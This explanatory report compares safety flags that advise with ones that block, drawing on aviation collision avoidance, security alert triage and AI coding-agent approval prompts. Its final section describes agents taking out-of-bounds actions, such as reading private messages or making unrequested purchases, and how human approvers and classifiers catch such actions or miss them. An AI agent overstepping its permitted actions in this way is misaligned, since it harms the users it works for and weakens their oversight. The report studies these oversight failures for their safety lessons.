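Learmount, an aviation journalist at FlightGlobal, reconstructs the sequence from the flight recorders and air traffic control tapes. The controller told the Tupolev crew to descend quickly, and they began within seven seconds. TCAS then told them to climb and the 757 crew to descend. The 757 crew obeyed TCAS immediately. One of the Tupolev pilots pointed out that the system said to climb, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated the order, and they kept descending even when TCAS told them to climb faster. The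 aircraft collided, and everyone on both died.

The Tupolev crew's choice was not dangerous in itself. The table shows what would have happened, in simplified form, with each combination of choices.

| | The 757 follows TCAS and descends | The 757 stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **The Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | They move apart | They move apart |
| **The Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | They collide | They move apart |

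Only one of the four combinations leads to a collision, and in that one the crews follow instructions from different sources. Better judgement in either cockpit might not have prevented this, because neither crew could be sure which instructions the other was following. They needed a rule that both knew in advance. The collision came about 36 seconds after the first TCAS instructions, which was too little time for the crews to work out which source to follow.

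According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, German investigators found that ICAO's rules on responding to TCAS were ambiguous and that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted them differently. The investigators also criticised how the Swiss company that ran air traffic control in the area trained controllers and managed safety.

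It makes sense to give TCAS priority over the controller because the two aircraft's TCAS units coordinate with each other, while the controller may not know what instructions the crews have received. Under ICAO procedures, a controller must not try to change an aircraft's path once its pilot reports following a TCAS instruction. This rule depends on the pilot reporting promptly.

Pilots also need a rule for when they don't follow TCAS. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the international federations of pilots and controllers, tells them never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the 757's descent would have separated the two aircraft. When two systems coordinate their instructions, doing nothing can be much safer than doing the opposite of an instruction.

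Clear rules have not stopped pilots from disregarding collision-avoidance instructions. In 2011, the collision-avoidance system on a small business jet over Switzerland told its two experienced pilots to climb, but they followed a controller's order to descend. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, the jet passed within 50 feet vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally of an Airbus. The pilots had broken their company's procedures, and investigators couldn't explain why.

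Companies that supervise AI agents could face a similar conflict if a monitoring tool orders one agent to undo a change while a human supervisor tells another to build on it. Each order might be safe on its own, so the company has to decide beforehand which one takes priority.

### Letting the autopilot comply

If pilots respond too slowly or too weakly, the autopilot could follow TCAS for them, as it can on some newer aircraft. *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) studied how airline pilots use such a system in a flight simulator. A controller guided them through heavy traffic to Dallas-Fort Worth, and the researchers urged them to use their best judgement.

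The pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. Changing the traffic display made no significant difference, but a training programme helped. Pritchett and Fleming report that automatic execution increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with instructions to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Such an instruction can seem wrong to pilots because they must first move towards the altitude of the aircraft they want to avoid.

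*Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) reports that pilots in an earlier experiment let the autopilot carry out the avoidance manoeuvre in 83% of runs. When they disconnected it, the guidance from the collision avoidance system (TCAS) had generally been confusing and the controller had given a conflicting instruction. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance* reports that automatic execution improved compliance on average, but pilots switched it off in some of the situations in which they had historically failed to comply by hand.

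Average compliance can be a poor guide to safety. Londner and Moss simulated nearly four million dangerous encounters to see how pilots' responses affected the risk of a near collision. In one version, every pilot who was told to climb or descend had the same 66% chance of complying. In another, the chance varied with the situation, as it did in the radar data. Average compliance was about the same in both versions, but the estimated risk was higher in the second because pilots were less likely to comply in the encounters where complying would have helped most. An automatic system that pilots switch off in the hardest cases could therefore improve average compliance a lot but reduce collisions much less.

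Automatic execution also created work for pilots afterwards. Once the danger had passed, they had trouble remembering which autopilot settings they had been using, so they had in effect lost some of the controller's earlier instructions about speed and altitude. The Philadelphia block on warfarin orders may have caused similar lapses. Designers of automatic interventions need to plan how people will resume their work afterwards.

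The pilots' and controllers' federations still advise pilots to leave the autopilot connected if it can follow TCAS, and to watch the manoeuvre closely. The simulator results suggest that pilots would find this advice easier to follow if they understood why TCAS had chosen a surprising manoeuvre.

### Taking control at the last moment

Fighter pilots sometimes can't respond to any warning because they have blacked out in a tight turn, lost track of which way is up, or concentrated so hard on a target that they don't notice the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (2011) argues that warnings alone had reached their limit on fighter aircraft, and that reducing accidents much further would require a system that could fly the aircraft out of danger.

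The US Air Force began fitting such a system, Auto GCAS, to its F-16 fighters in 2014. It predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude, and compares the path with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, the system prompts the pilot if a crash is likely. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a steep climb with a force of five times normal gravity, and then returns control to the pilot.

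Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the three requirements that the designers had to meet, in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack targets on the ground and fly in close formation without the system taking over.
3. Prevent collisions.

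Preventing collisions comes last, even though it is the system's purpose, because fighter pilots often fly towards the ground deliberately. A system that pulled up early would ruin attacks and could endanger pilots in combat, so they would have good reason to turn it off.

The designers dealt with this mainly through timing. In the first rescue, the system pulled an F-16 out of a steep attack "at the very last possible second", a programme manager told Air Force Magazine. By then, nearly any pilot who was going to pull up would already have done it, so an intervention is much more likely to be right.

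Giving automation the authority to pull a plane out of a dive can also make it more accurate, because it can wait longer before acting. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to notice it, understand it and act, which takes seconds. Suppose, using invented figures, that in 1,000 steep dives one pilot has lost consciousness and 999 are in full control. When the warning has to sound, 200 of the pilots in control may still be diving, so only one warning in 201 would be correct. If automation can wait until just one of those 200 is still diving, half of its interventions will be correct.

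The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, reports 12 rescues involving 13 pilots. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those crashes.

Both organisations have an interest in the system's success, and neither account includes how often it took control unnecessarily, so the record is better evidence of its benefits than of its drawbacks. Still, a rescue is fairly easy to verify when an aircraft is a second or so from the ground and the pilot hasn't reacted.

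### Acting again and again on one sensor

Boeing's 737 MAX also had software that could move the aircraft without the pilot's consent. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down.

MCAS could activate on data from a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. That sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight and an Ethiopian Airlines flight. MCAS then pushed the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could no longer recover, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. The two crashes happened within five months of each other and killed 346 people (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020).

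The pilots were poorly prepared to stop it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilot manual, and the crews faced several other alarms at the same time, Good Morning America reports. The committee's *Final Committee Report* adds that Boeing had rejected a light to show when MCAS was active. A crew that saw the nose drop therefore had to work out the cause while trying to keep the aircraft in the air.

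Boeing had evidence that pilots could take too long to respond to an unwanted activation. In a 2012 simulator test, a company test pilot needed more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to one, and called the result "catastrophic", CBS News reports. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, according to Courthouse News. In 2016, one Boeing employee asked about repeated activations and another questioned the use of a single sensor, but congressional investigators found that the company had not thoroughly investigated these concerns.

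### Why one system saved pilots and the other didn't

Both systems could overrule a pilot, so authority alone doesn't explain their different records. The table compares their designs.

| | F-16 ground-collision system | Original MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence it acted on | Position, altitude and a terrain map | One angle sensor |
| Timing | When the pilot's last chance was about to pass | As soon as the sensor showed too high an angle |
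| Warning before it acted | A prompt to the pilot | None |
| Limit on its action | One recovery, within the limits of aircraft and pilot | Could push the nose down repeatedly |
| What pilots knew | It was there to prevent ground collisions | Not mentioned in the pilot manual |
| How the pilot kept or regained control | By responding to the prompt, or when the recovery ended | By diagnosing the fault and stopping the system |

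The most obvious flaw is relying on a single sensor. If a sensor gives a dangerously wrong reading on one flight in 10,000, a system that relies on it alone will act wrongly at the same rate. If the system acts only when two sensors agree, and they fail independently, both will be wrong on one flight in 100 million. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because ice or a maintenance error could affect both sensors.

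Adding a second sensor also makes the system less available. If the system shuts down whenever the two sensors disagree, it will be unavailable on about one flight in 5,000, twice as often as one sensor fails. That is worthwhile if the aircraft can fly safely without the system, as it normally could without MCAS, but not if the system has to work every time. The US aviation regulator required MCAS to use data from two sensors before the 737 MAX could fly again, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020).

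The bad data was much more dangerous because MCAS could act on the same false reading repeatedly. If it had pushed the nose down once and stopped, the crews would have had one mistake to correct. But the original design let it push the nose down again after each attempt to recover, even though a pilot pulling the nose up is evidence that something may be wrong.

Waiting longer would not by itself have fixed MCAS, because the false sensor reading persisted. Late action works well on the F-16 because the ground stays still and a pilot in control will normally pull up in time, so the danger becomes easier to confirm as it gets closer.

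A comparison of two systems can't show how much each difference contributed to the outcomes, especially when the F-16 system intervenes in an emergency and MCAS adjusted how an airliner handled. But the crews' lack of information was a serious problem, however much it contributed. Pilots can't override a system quickly if they don't know what it is doing, and they need enough time if the design relies on them to correct its mistakes. At Boeing, the guidelines allowed four seconds, but a company test pilot needed more than ten.

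## Why do security teams miss attacks that their tools flagged?

An airline pilot may go eight years between collision-avoidance instructions, but a computer-security team can get tens of thousands of alerts in a day. Attackers also try to make their activity look like ordinary traffic. At the retailer Target in 2013 and the phone-software company 3CX in 2023, security tools raised correct alerts, but each company took about a week or more to act on them.

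### How an alert gets closed

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks, often day and night. Firewalls, intrusion detection systems and software on individual computers send it records of activity. A central system combines these records and raises an alert when they match a rule, for example when one computer contacts hundreds of others within a few seconds. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites vendor documentation that describes large companies' systems taking in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day.

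Many security operations centres divide the work as *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes. A junior analyst investigates each alert first and passes anything too complex to a more senior analyst, who works out which systems the attack has reached and may block the activity or deactivate an account.

Suppose a security tool flags an office computer for probing other machines for open connections. The analyst looks up the computer's owner and purpose, checks what else it has been doing and asks whether anyone planned a scan. If it is the company's own vulnerability scanner, the analyst records the alert as harmless and closes it. Closing an alert ends the investigation but doesn't stop the activity. Mistakenly closing a correct alert, or never opening it, therefore has the same result as a doctor's harmful override.

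Some analysts couldn't stop an attack even if they recognised it. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners at seven security operations centres, five of which monitored other organisations' networks for a fee. A lead analyst at one of these five said the team had no authority to shut down a customer's communications and could only notify the customer. Others described pressure to report anything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or incurring a fine. Reporting this way passes false alarms on to the customer, who may know less about attacks.

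### The base rate in intrusion detection

When attacks are rare, even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms, as in the earlier example of 100,000 agent commands. Axelsson made this argument about computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The paper's example is a small installation with a couple of dozen users, whose computers log 1,000,000 records a day. Two intrusions a day each leave traces in ten records, so only 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an attack.

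If the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms are correct. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, about 2% are correct. As in the earlier example, the hit rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would log more records, while the number of attacks would probably not grow as quickly.

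Axelsson also predicted that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms even if there were few enough to investigate them all. No one had tested this in computer security, so Axelsson based the prediction on research in power stations and factories. The prediction may be too pessimistic where checks are quick, as in the chemical-plant experiments, where students needed eight seconds. Checking a security alert usually takes much longer.

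The calculation treats each small group of records as a separate case, but a detector can do better by judging larger units. Suppose the same installation has 50 computers and attackers break into two of them each day. If a detector assesses each computer's activity over a whole day, the base rate is 4%. With a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 81% of its alarms would be correct (2 ÷ 2.48). But a verdict on a whole day's activity may arrive after the attacker has left with the data.

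### Harmless alerts that are technically correct

One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that 99% of the centre's alarms were false positives. When asked what this meant, practitioners distinguished false alarms from benign triggers. A false alarm goes off when nothing relevant to security has happened. A benign trigger correctly detects what its rule describes, but there is a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule may correctly report an outdated version of Java that the company keeps because an old system needs it. The researchers concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers.

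Interviewees described harmless activity that looked suspicious. One customer sold a product with "drop table" in its name, apparently a folding table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The team couldn't switch off the rule, because a real attack would look the same. At another centre, analysts spent time investigating a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team sitting next to them didn't know about it either.

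The distinction between false positives and benign triggers may explain an apparent conflict between two studies. In a survey of 20 practitioners by Alahmadi and colleagues, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives and two disagreed. But 15 of the 18 analysts and managers whom Kokulu and colleagues interviewed said false positives were not a major problem. People who don't count benign triggers as false positives could truthfully say this even if they closed many harmless alerts. Five of Kokulu's interviewees complained about large volumes of irrelevant threat information. Both groups of participants were small and came largely through the researchers' contacts, so the conflict could also reflect differences between workplaces.

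In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted these categories among 14.4 million network alerts from an American supercomputing centre between December 2020 and July 2022.

| Cause of the alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 27.4% |
| Benign trigger | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 23.7% |

The positive predictive value of these alerts depends on what counts as correct. It is about 0.01% if only successful attacks count, at least 27% if failed attempts count too, and at least 76% if an alert is correct whenever its rule matched what happened. A vendor could advertise the last figure even though almost none of the alerts an analyst sees are successful attacks. The useful figure for deciding whether a flag deserves attention is the share of alerts that call for some action, which lies somewhere between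 the first two.

Benign triggers also need a different remedy from false alarms. A better detector won't remove them, because the detector already identifies the activity correctly. Information about the organisation helps, such as an up-to-date list of machines and notice of planned changes. In Kokulu and colleagues' interviews, the most common complaint was that teams couldn't see everything on the network they were protecting.

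Teams can also write exceptions for known harmless activity, but each exception creates a blind spot. If the software ignores everything the company's vulnerability scanner does, it will also ignore an attacker who takes over the scanner. One manager told Kokulu and colleagues that a team could eliminate every false positive, but it would then miss some real attacks.

### Too many alerts, and too few people at night

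The supercomputing centre's nine-person security team received about 13,800 alerts a day, even after software had dealt with some automatically. If each alert took five minutes, the team would need 143 people working eight-hour shifts. Nine people can't read each alert, so they have to rely on summaries, priorities and rules.

A correct alert can go unanswered for hours under these conditions. At 3:42 one morning in November 2021, an attacker got into one of the centre's database servers through an account that had no password. Two minutes later, the attacker downloaded files to the server and began using it to scan other organisations' computers, and the first alert appeared. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, about three and a half hours after that alert. By then the attack had triggered 1,101 alerts, while an average computer there triggered 0.14 in four hours.

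The time of day probably contributed. In the centre's records since 2002, more attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts made most of their discoveries during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. Someone was always on duty, but fewer people worked at night. A team that wants faster responses might gain more from adding a night analyst than from improving its detector.

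Ignored alerts don't explain every missed attack. Yang and colleagues compared network alerts with 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 and found no relevant alert for four of them. Account owners noticed two of the four, and other people or tools caught the other two. The data did not include alerts from software on individual computers, which might have detected some of the four.

### How well analysts judge the alerts they read

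Analysts face other difficulties besides time pressure and volume. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European security operations centre 30 minutes to judge six real cases from their own workplace. The analysts had their usual tools but could not use AI.

The 12 analysts made the right decision 60 times out of 72 (83%). All of them recognised a scheduled vulnerability scan as harmless, but only nine recognised the threat when an alert showed a computer trying to contact a server that attackers used to control infected machines. The security system had already blocked the connection, so all was well, as one analyst roughly put it. This is a mistake, because an infected computer remains infected after a firewall blocks one of its messages.

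Only 22 of the 60 correct decisions came with an adequate explanation. Some analysts repeated the alert's name, and others relied on a sense that the traffic looked normal. Relying on that sense may work in familiar cases, but an attacker who imitates normal traffic is trying to create it. Many participants also complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the list of machines, and they hadn't found it in the time they had.

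The study covered only twelve people at one centre, so its results can't be generalised to all analysts. A third of the cases were real threats, far more than in normal work, so analysts could miss a larger share of threats on an ordinary day because of the low-prevalence effect described earlier.

### Target's unanswered alerts

The 2013 breach at Target is the standard example of an ignored security alert. Most of the dates below come from the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report that draws on press coverage and expert analyses. Months before the breach, Target had installed a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye.

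| Date in 2013 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 November | Attackers entered Target's network, reportedly with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor |
| 15 to 28 November | They put card-stealing software on a small number of tills |
| About 28 November | Antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on a server |
| 30 November | The attackers had reached most of the tills. They installed software to move the stolen data out, and FireEye's system raised an urgent alert |
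| 2 and 3 December | Data began to leave the network. The attackers updated their software twice, which set off more alerts |
| 12 December | The US Justice Department contacted Target, which began to investigate |
| 19 December | Target announced the breach |

The first FireEye alert came two days before any data left the network. A security team in Bangalore saw it and passed it to headquarters in Minneapolis, where nobody stopped the attack. The thieves took details of 40 million payment cards and 70 million other customer records.

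A Target spokeswoman said the company's team had evaluated the flagged activity and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up, according to NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, which carries a Reuters report. The alert had the generic label "malware.binary" and gave little sign of how serious the threat was. Two outside security experts thought Target probably received hundreds of such alerts a day, though neither had inside knowledge of the case. As in the San Francisco overdose, the warning about an exceptional danger seems to have looked like a routine one.

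The attackers may also have taken advantage of busy periods. They moved data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it among normal business traffic. Axelsson mentions similar advice from 1948 that burglars should set off the alarm while the building is in use, when guards are accustomed to false alarms.

FireEye's system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had reportedly turned this function off before the attack. Experts said the vast majority of FireEye's customers did the same, because the system sometimes mistook harmless data for malware, and blocking that data could stop a company's email and web traffic. A security chief at the aircraft maker Bombardier Aerospace also called the decision "not unusual", according to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach* (2014).

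Bloomberg Businessweek argued that automatic deletion could have stopped the breach without any human action. That is plausible but not certain. Deletion would have removed the software that carried data out of the network, but the attackers would still have had access, and their other software would have kept collecting card numbers at the tills, so they might have found another way to get the data out. Deletion would at least have delayed them and given Target more time to respond.

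Turning the function off was reasonable only if people could respond quickly to the remaining alerts. Target had in effect replaced a blocking flag with an advisory one, which went unanswered for 12 days.

### 3CX and the trusted program

People paid plenty of attention to the alerts about 3CX's desktop phone app for businesses, but they drew the wrong conclusion. In March 2023, attackers hid malicious code in an official update that carried 3CX's genuine digital signature. On 22 March, SentinelOne's security software began to flag the app's behaviour and quarantine the app.

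Customers asked on 3CX's support forum whether these were false alarms, and some discussed exempting the app from their security software. A 3CX support employee suggested they raise it with SentinelOne. The company's chief executive later said that 3CX had checked the app with VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, and had found no problem. On 29 March another security company, CrowdStrike, publicly reported malicious activity from the app. 3CX then confirmed the compromise and told customers to uninstall it.

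The first guess was understandable, because security tools often flag legitimate programs by mistake and signed updates from established companies are seldom malicious. The number of complaints didn't settle the question, since one faulty detection rule would have produced the same alert for every customer. But 3CX also seems to have made an error of omission by treating the lack of alerts from other antivirus programs as evidence of safety. Many of those programs look for known malicious code, and this code was new, whereas SentinelOne's software had reacted to what the app did when it ran.

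Unlike the alerts at Target, SentinelOne's flag had the authority to block, but customers could lift the block by making an exception. Those who did were relying on advice from a company whose systems the attackers had broken into. The security company Mandiant later traced the intrusion to a 3CX employee who had installed a compromised program from another software maker.

It would have been better to resolve the question by having someone independent of 3CX examine what the flagged update did. Until then, customers could have kept the update quarantined and made their calls through 3CX's web version. Waiting a week would have inconvenienced most businesses, but running the update could have given the attackers access to their computers.

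### Can AI read the alerts first?

If people can't read every alert, software could remove the harmless ones before anyone sees them. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI systems that filter, rank, combine or explain security alerts. One of these systems, DeepCASE, groups similar sequences of events so that an analyst can judge a whole group at once. It reduced analysts' workload by about 90% in a test that included real company data. Another, by Ban and colleagues, identified 99.6% of the most critical alerts at one organisation, with very few false alarms. Ban is also an author of the review.

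However, researchers had tested only a small share of the systems in working security centres. Studies of software that links related alerts relied almost entirely on public benchmarks or simulated attacks. The security software company Splunk promotes a method that adds up risk points for each user or computer and alerts an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Its own documentation reports large reductions in alerts, but Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evidence on how well the commercial versions work.

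A filter also has more authority than it appears to, because it can keep an analyst from learning about an attack, even though it can't block one. The survey gives 2% as a typical limit on the share of malicious alerts that a working filter may suppress. Whether that is safe depends on how many alerts an attack produces. The attack on the supercomputing centre's database set off 1,101 alerts, and a filter would be unlikely to hide all of them unless it made the same mistake each time. But an insider who used the same centre's computers to mine cryptocurrency set off only one alert, so a filter with a 2% miss rate would have a 2% chance of hiding the case completely.

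Attackers can make a filter more likely to suppress alerts about them if they learn what it treats as harmless and imitate it. Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of working filters seldom reported a defence against this. A team can limit the damage by having analysts read a random sample of suppressed alerts, which would also show whether the filter's miss rate is rising.

### Browser warnings with no way past

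Browser makers have tried both advisory and blocking warnings on ordinary users. When a browser connects to a secure website, it checks the site's certificate, a digital document used to verify the site's identity. A faulty certificate can mean that someone is intercepting the connection, but far more often the site's owner has let the certificate expire or set it up badly, so most certificate warnings are benign triggers.

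A 2013 study by Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked through 70.2% of certificate warnings, while Firefox users clicked through about a third. Users clicked through fewer warnings about malware and phishing sites, about a quarter in Chrome and a tenth in Firefox.

The gap between the browsers suggests that design affects behaviour. Firefox required more clicks to continue, and by default it remembered a user's exceptions, so people saw fewer repeats of the same warning. But the users were not a random sample, and people who chose Firefox may already have been more careful.

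Some websites prevent users from continuing past a certificate warning. Under HTTP Strict Transport Security, a standard published in 2012, a site can require browsers to connect to it only securely. If its certificate later fails the check, the browser shows an error page with no button to continue. Browsers also carry a built-in list of sites that have opted in, which protects people on their first visit.

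This block works well partly because the site's owner asks for it. A bank knows it intends to keep its certificate valid at all times, so a faulty certificate on its site is much stronger evidence of an attack than one on a neglected hobby page. If the bank lets its certificate expire, it loses customers until it installs a new one, so it has a strong reason to fix the error as well as the ability to do so. Ordinary users don't know what the bank intends and can't fix the certificate themselves.

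Some false blocks still affect people who can do little about them. A wrong date on a visitor's computer can make a valid certificate look expired, and a hotel's Wi-Fi login page can interfere with secure connections. An error page that mentions the computer's clock helps visitors with the wrong date without weakening the block.

### Letting software cut off accounts and machines

Security software can now contain an attack by itself. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption, for example, can disable a user's account or cut a computer off from other machines while an attack is under way. Analysts can reverse these actions. Software that acts within seconds would have helped at the supercomputing centre, where the attacker had more than three hours before anyone intervened.

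There is little public data on how often such systems stop legitimate work, but Yang and colleagues' records give some idea for a simpler kind of containment. From 2020, the supercomputing centre used software that automatically blocked the network addresses behind certain alerts. It handled 44.9% of all alerts. About 39% of the alerts it acted on (17.5% of all alerts) were benign triggers, even though its designers had limited it to patterns in which they had high confidence.

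This figure probably overstates the harm. Many of the benign triggers came from security companies that the centre had hired to probe its defences, and a few busy scanners can produce many alerts. The most persistent address in the records, active on 573 days, belonged to an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking system. The figures don't show how many researchers lost access to their work. But they do show that a high-confidence match to a pattern doesn't establish that the activity is malicious, since a hired tester's scan can look identical to a criminal's.

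The centre kept extending the system despite these errors. After studying the database attack, it added a rule to block repeated login attempts like those the attacker made from the captured server. Blocking an outside address usually disrupts little legitimate work, and the team can undo it. Disabling an employee's account or isolating a payroll server can disrupt much more, so evidence strong enough to justify blocking an address may be too weak to justify either of these actions.

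Security tools can also cause serious damage without raising a flag. They need deep access to a computer to detect attacks early and to prevent attackers from switching them off. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its security software, which runs in the innermost part of Windows. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million computers around the world. Many could not restart normally, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments.

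Sending updates to a small group of computers first would limit this risk. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the 8.5 million computers that crashed and stopped when those failed, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99% would have to wait longer for protection against new attacks. A delay of an hour or two seems reasonable for most updates, but a company might accept a higher risk of crashes when attackers are already exploiting a new weakness.

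## Do people catch an AI agent's dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

Developers who supervise AI coding agents approve almost everything, even though they can see a command before it runs and refuse it. This should make a dangerous command easier to stop than the suspicious activity behind a security alert, which has usually started before an analyst gets the alert. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code and has since handed most of the approving to software.

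### What developers approve

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex. As with doctors' override rates, the 97% figure doesn't prove this on its own, because most of the commands were probably harmless. Plan rejections are also hard to compare with command rejections. Anthropic's documentation explains that a developer who rejects a plan can tell Claude what to change, so many rejections are probably requests for a different approach. They are some evidence that developers read plans, but not that they would notice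 a danger in one.

Developers' settings are better evidence that they don't want to judge every command. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites earlier Anthropic research on how often people let the agent run without asking for approval. The rate was about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions and more than 40% by 750 sessions.

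Anthropic called this a "steady accumulation of trust". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, raises another possibility, that people keep approving out of habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the work. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the figure without anyone becoming more trusting.

Even a careful reader would miss the danger in some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and counts the user's review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent run everything without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains.

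### A planted command

To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it could do no harm.

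The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. In this setting, a second AI model, called a classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

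The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier caught 943 commands (937 + 6), or 89.6%. That is 0.6 percentage points more than the classifier caught alone and 76 points more than the testers caught alone.

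People and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked (137 of 937) but only 5.2% of those it allowed (6 of 116). If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed may have looked less alarming, but they were the ones where human review was most needed.

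### How far the result goes

The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for a small flaw in the study to explain. Still, the testers probably did worse than developers would at work, though the experiment can't show by how much. They had no projects of their own to protect and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage, so they may have read less carefully.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the habituation described earlier, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If the command appeared after a fixed time, the testers who clicked fastest would have answered the most prompts before seeing it. Part of the decline would then reflect differences between testers rather than each tester becoming less attentive.

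Anthropic also doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment. This matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic has published a low false-block rate for its own staff's work, but that rate came from an earlier version of the classifier and different commands. The company also sells Claude Code, so it has an interest in showing that customers can safely leave the agent running for hours.

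The experiment's biggest limitation for deciding how much authority to give a flag is that it also asked developers to approve routine commands. Because a prompt appeared for nearly every command, developers couldn't infer from it whether a particular command was dangerous. The experiment therefore measured how people respond to constant approval requests, not to rare warnings that appear only when something looks wrong.

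### Would a more selective prompt help?

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) came closer to testing a selective prompt. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven of these were part of the job, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

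One group had to allow or deny each of 18 actions, seven of which were out of bounds, and blocked 59.6% of those seven. That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's experiment, but the task was easier. The prompts used plain language, there were seven out-of-bounds actions rather than one in a whole session, and participants spent less than two and a half minutes on the prompts in total.

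For a second group, an AI model reviewed the actions first. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the job. This raised the share of approval requests that should have been refused from 39% to 70%, but the group still blocked only 53.9% of the seven, no more than the people who reviewed every action. If the model could have blocked actions itself, it would have stopped all seven, along with three that the job required.

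Selective warnings may still be useful despite this result. The prompts described each action in the same neutral words for both groups, so a prompt that explained what was wrong might have worked better. The session was also too short for the first group to tire of harmless prompts. And some participants may have welcomed the extra actions, since 84% of the second group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight.

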